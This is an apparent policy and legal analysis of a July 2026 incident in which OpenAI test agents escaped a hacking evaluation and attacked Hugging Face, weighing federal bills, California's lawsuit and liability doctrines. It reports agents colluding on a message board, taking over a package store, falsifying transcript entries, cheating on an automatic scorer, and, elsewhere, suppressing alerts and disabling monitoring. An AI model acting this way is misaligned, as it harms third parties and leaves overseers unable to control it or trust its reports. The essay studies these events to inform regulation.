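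A lawyer could argue either side of this. The agents took over OpenAI's package store and falsified entries in their transcripts, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer.

Even if California's reporting duty applied, its deadline was too long to help. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board on 27 June, so a report would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was under way. New York's limit is 72 hours, according to Davis Polk. A report by 30 June would have reached officials at least a week before the break-in. But these are mainly disclosure laws, so officials would still have had to understand what a message board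 among agents meant and persuade OpenAI to stop.

### Three federal proposals

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). OpenAI mostly had that ability, and used it on 19 July. A tested switch might have helped it find the related model it missed until 29 July, but the larger failure was that nobody decided to stop the tests in June.

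Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill grew out of a draft published in June and was not a response to the attack. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that she supported the draft because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. She has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal backing.

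Two more proposals followed in the first week of December. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
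| Who evaluates | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external deployment |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
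| Status on 5 December 2026 | House bill without a Republican sponsor | Senate bill, announced on 3 December | Discussion draft, published on 2 December |

The SAFE AI Act has two more provisions that the others lack. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this second provision would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

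None of these proposals is law. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a new Congress controlled by Democrats. President Trump still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His administration has since moved somewhat toward oversight. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as formalizing the administration's current approach to releases, and report that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

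### The July tests under each proposal

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so MONITOR's approval requirement would never have applied to it. This is odd, because one of Schiff's reasons for legislating was that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", as he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). His concern fits the agent-centred picture, but the bill's main power is to control releases, which comes from the assistant-centred one. In the same article he praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, which would have addressed the problem more directly.

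An approval system could even increase this kind of risk. Evaluators have to test what a model can do before anyone approves it, and OpenAI was testing for dangerous capabilities when its agents escaped. A law that requires more of these tests should also set rules for containing them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have applied earlier, because its July text covers catastrophic risk from developing a model as well as from deploying it. A licensed organization would assess whether the largest developers' policies and monitoring are adequate. Before July, such an assessor could have asked why OpenAI was not running its monitors on these tests. But an assessor who periodically reviews a whole company might easily overlook one test environment, and the bill's incident reports would have come after the attack.

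Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it internally. That duty could have stopped the July tests only if running a model in an evaluation counts as deployment. If it doesn't, the evaluators would still have been on site. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test could continue, and an official with no stake in finishing it might have disagreed. The Commerce Secretary could then have issued an emergency order if someone had recognized the danger. The liability rule would have applied last, once Hugging Face had costs to recover.

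The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, two years after the attack. METR estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or five times in 18 months. At that rate, agents that now complete 27-hour tasks with a 50% success rate would be succeeded by agents that do the same for tasks of about 860 hours, or five months of full-time human work. The trend may not last that long, but if the government waits until its evaluators are ready, it will be testing very different systems from the ones that prompted the law.

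### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco without waiting for Congress to act. He sued under two laws written without AI in mind. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares.

The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also says OpenAI misled the public about safety. The complaint describes models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This description is close to the agent-centred picture, but the complaint alleges wrongdoing by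 OpenAI, so the state does not have to show what the agents wanted.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. They say the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves. American courts are now considering alleged harms from both chatbot answers and agents' actions in cases against the same company.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned activity. The complaint about unequal treatment may be fair, but it does little to show that the attack was unforeseeable. If every lab knew that agents might misbehave in this way, OpenAI could have expected it too. OpenAI's better argument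 is that knowing agents cheat on tests is different from expecting hundreds of them to attack another company. The state can respond by citing the warnings OpenAI staff saw in June and early July.

The nuisance claim seems harder to prove. The agents broke into one company and accessed five customer datasets, which mainly harmed that company and those customers. Bonta therefore relies on the future danger that OpenAI's practices pose to infrastructure and the public. He cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

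He wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. Two defendants would owe about $265,000 if the court counted only the 53 or so undisclosed incidents (53 × 2 × $2,500), and $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The order would probably matter more for future agents than the money would, because a judge could in principle impose isolation and monitoring that no statute yet requires.

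### Who acted?

A private victim such as Hugging Face would have to use other parts of the law, and each assumes something about who acted. Negligence law asks whether a person or company failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes express this with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is reasonable if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is what it costs, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that monitoring a test costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a $10 million break-in from 5 percent to 1 percent. It prevents an expected loss of $400,000, so leaving it out is careless.

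Under this approach, the agent is a hazard, like the barge, and only people can be at fault. This works fairly well for the July attack, because OpenAI had monitors that it did not run on these tests. But if a developer takes every sensible precaution and an agent still escapes through an unknown flaw, nobody has been careless and the victim bears the loss. Courts also often restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm, which could include much of the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion.

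Product liability can make a manufacturer pay even if it was careful, but the victim must show that the company supplied a defective product. OpenAI had not supplied its research model to anyone, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. It also isn't obvious what the defect would be, since the model was persistent and collaborative, as OpenAI had trained it to be.

In agency law, an employer usually pays for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of her work. This rule assumes the employee is a person with legal duties of her own, which an AI system is not. Courts reasoning by analogy might hold OpenAI responsible, because an employer often has to pay when a worker does her job by a forbidden method, and these agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. But an employer usually isn't liable when the worker acts for her own purposes. An agent with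 lasting goals of the kind Bostrom described would be acting for its own purposes, so its victims could have the weakest claim even though this kind of agent is the most dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act would avoid much of this by tying liability to what the model did, but it would need a clear definition of "unintended". The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 intended their break-ins, while Anthropic did not. If the user's intention counts, the developer would be liable for misalignment but not for misuse. If the developer's intention counts, the developer would be liable for nearly every crime a customer commits with an agent.

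### Developers, deployers and insurers

The case for making developers pay for the damage their agents cause is that they control the training and see failures across all their customers. They can also spread the cost of accidents through their prices. Third parties whose systems are damaged never agreed to the risk. When a developer runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did in July, there is nobody else to share the blame.

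Deployers have a different kind of control, because they choose the agent's task, its permissions and how often it must ask for approval. Suppose a furniture maker can spend €500 a year on payment checks that reduce the annual chance of a €100,000 loss from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The checks prevent an average of €1,500 in losses a year, so they are worth buying. But if the developer has to cover every loss, the furniture maker has little reason to buy them.

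Insurers could give both sides a reason to be careful by charging more for an agent with broad permissions or refusing to cover one without a monitor. But insurers set prices using records of past losses, and those records are short for agents. Many losses could also occur at once, because a fault in one popular model could affect a thousand customers on the same day, whereas burglaries are mostly independent of one another. Neither an insurer nor a developer can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so for the worst outcomes, liability cannot replace rules that apply in advance.

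A reasonable division would make deployers liable when they ignored sensible limits on access, and developers liable when an agent harms a third party even though the deployer followed those limits. Courts would still have to decide many cases that fall between the two. The July attack does not test this division, which is one reason to be cautious about using the attack as a model for liability law.

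### Objections to legislating after one attack

Critics can fairly say that the attack was unusual and that a law written around it will miss the next one. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, call this an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may entrench bad policies and late ones leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first, because companies design their own safety practices and the state checks their claims. The dilemma is a good reason not to write the details of one sandbox into a statute, but a weaker reason to delay general duties to monitor tests and report escapes, especially if OpenAI did have more than 80 incidents.

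Lawsuits may also lead developers to publish less, since Bonta's case draws on reports that OpenAI published voluntarily. Mandatory reporting largely solves this problem, because a company that must disclose an incident gains little from silence. SB 53 would work better if its definition of an incident clearly covered an escape in which nobody is hurt.

Cost was already a concern in New York. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments were meant to make those obligations more specific. Most of these laws and bills apply mainly to a few very large companies, which can afford auditors. Monitoring agents costs these companies more than paperwork does, but OpenAI has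 already accepted a computing overhead of about 20 percent for it.

The objection is more serious for open-weight models, because their developers cannot shut down the copies that people have downloaded. If developers were liable for whatever those copies did, many would stop publishing, and users might turn to models from countries where American judgments are hard to enforce. Lawmakers could limit liability to problems a developer could have found or prevented before release. The duty to contain agents during testing needs no such limit, because the developer still holds the only copy.

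The longest-running dispute has been over federal authority. Obernolte wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were also considering a draft that would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A national regulator makes sense for agents that can attack a company in any state. But the patchwork is less of a burden than it sounds, because New York rewrote its law to match California's.

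States also have reason to fear that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators that month for binding standards, independent tests before both internal and external deployment, and freedom for states to go further. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could prevent stronger rules. All three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. If one of them passes, developers will have to meet the federal minimum and any further requirements California sets, as is already the case for many other hazards regulated in the United States.
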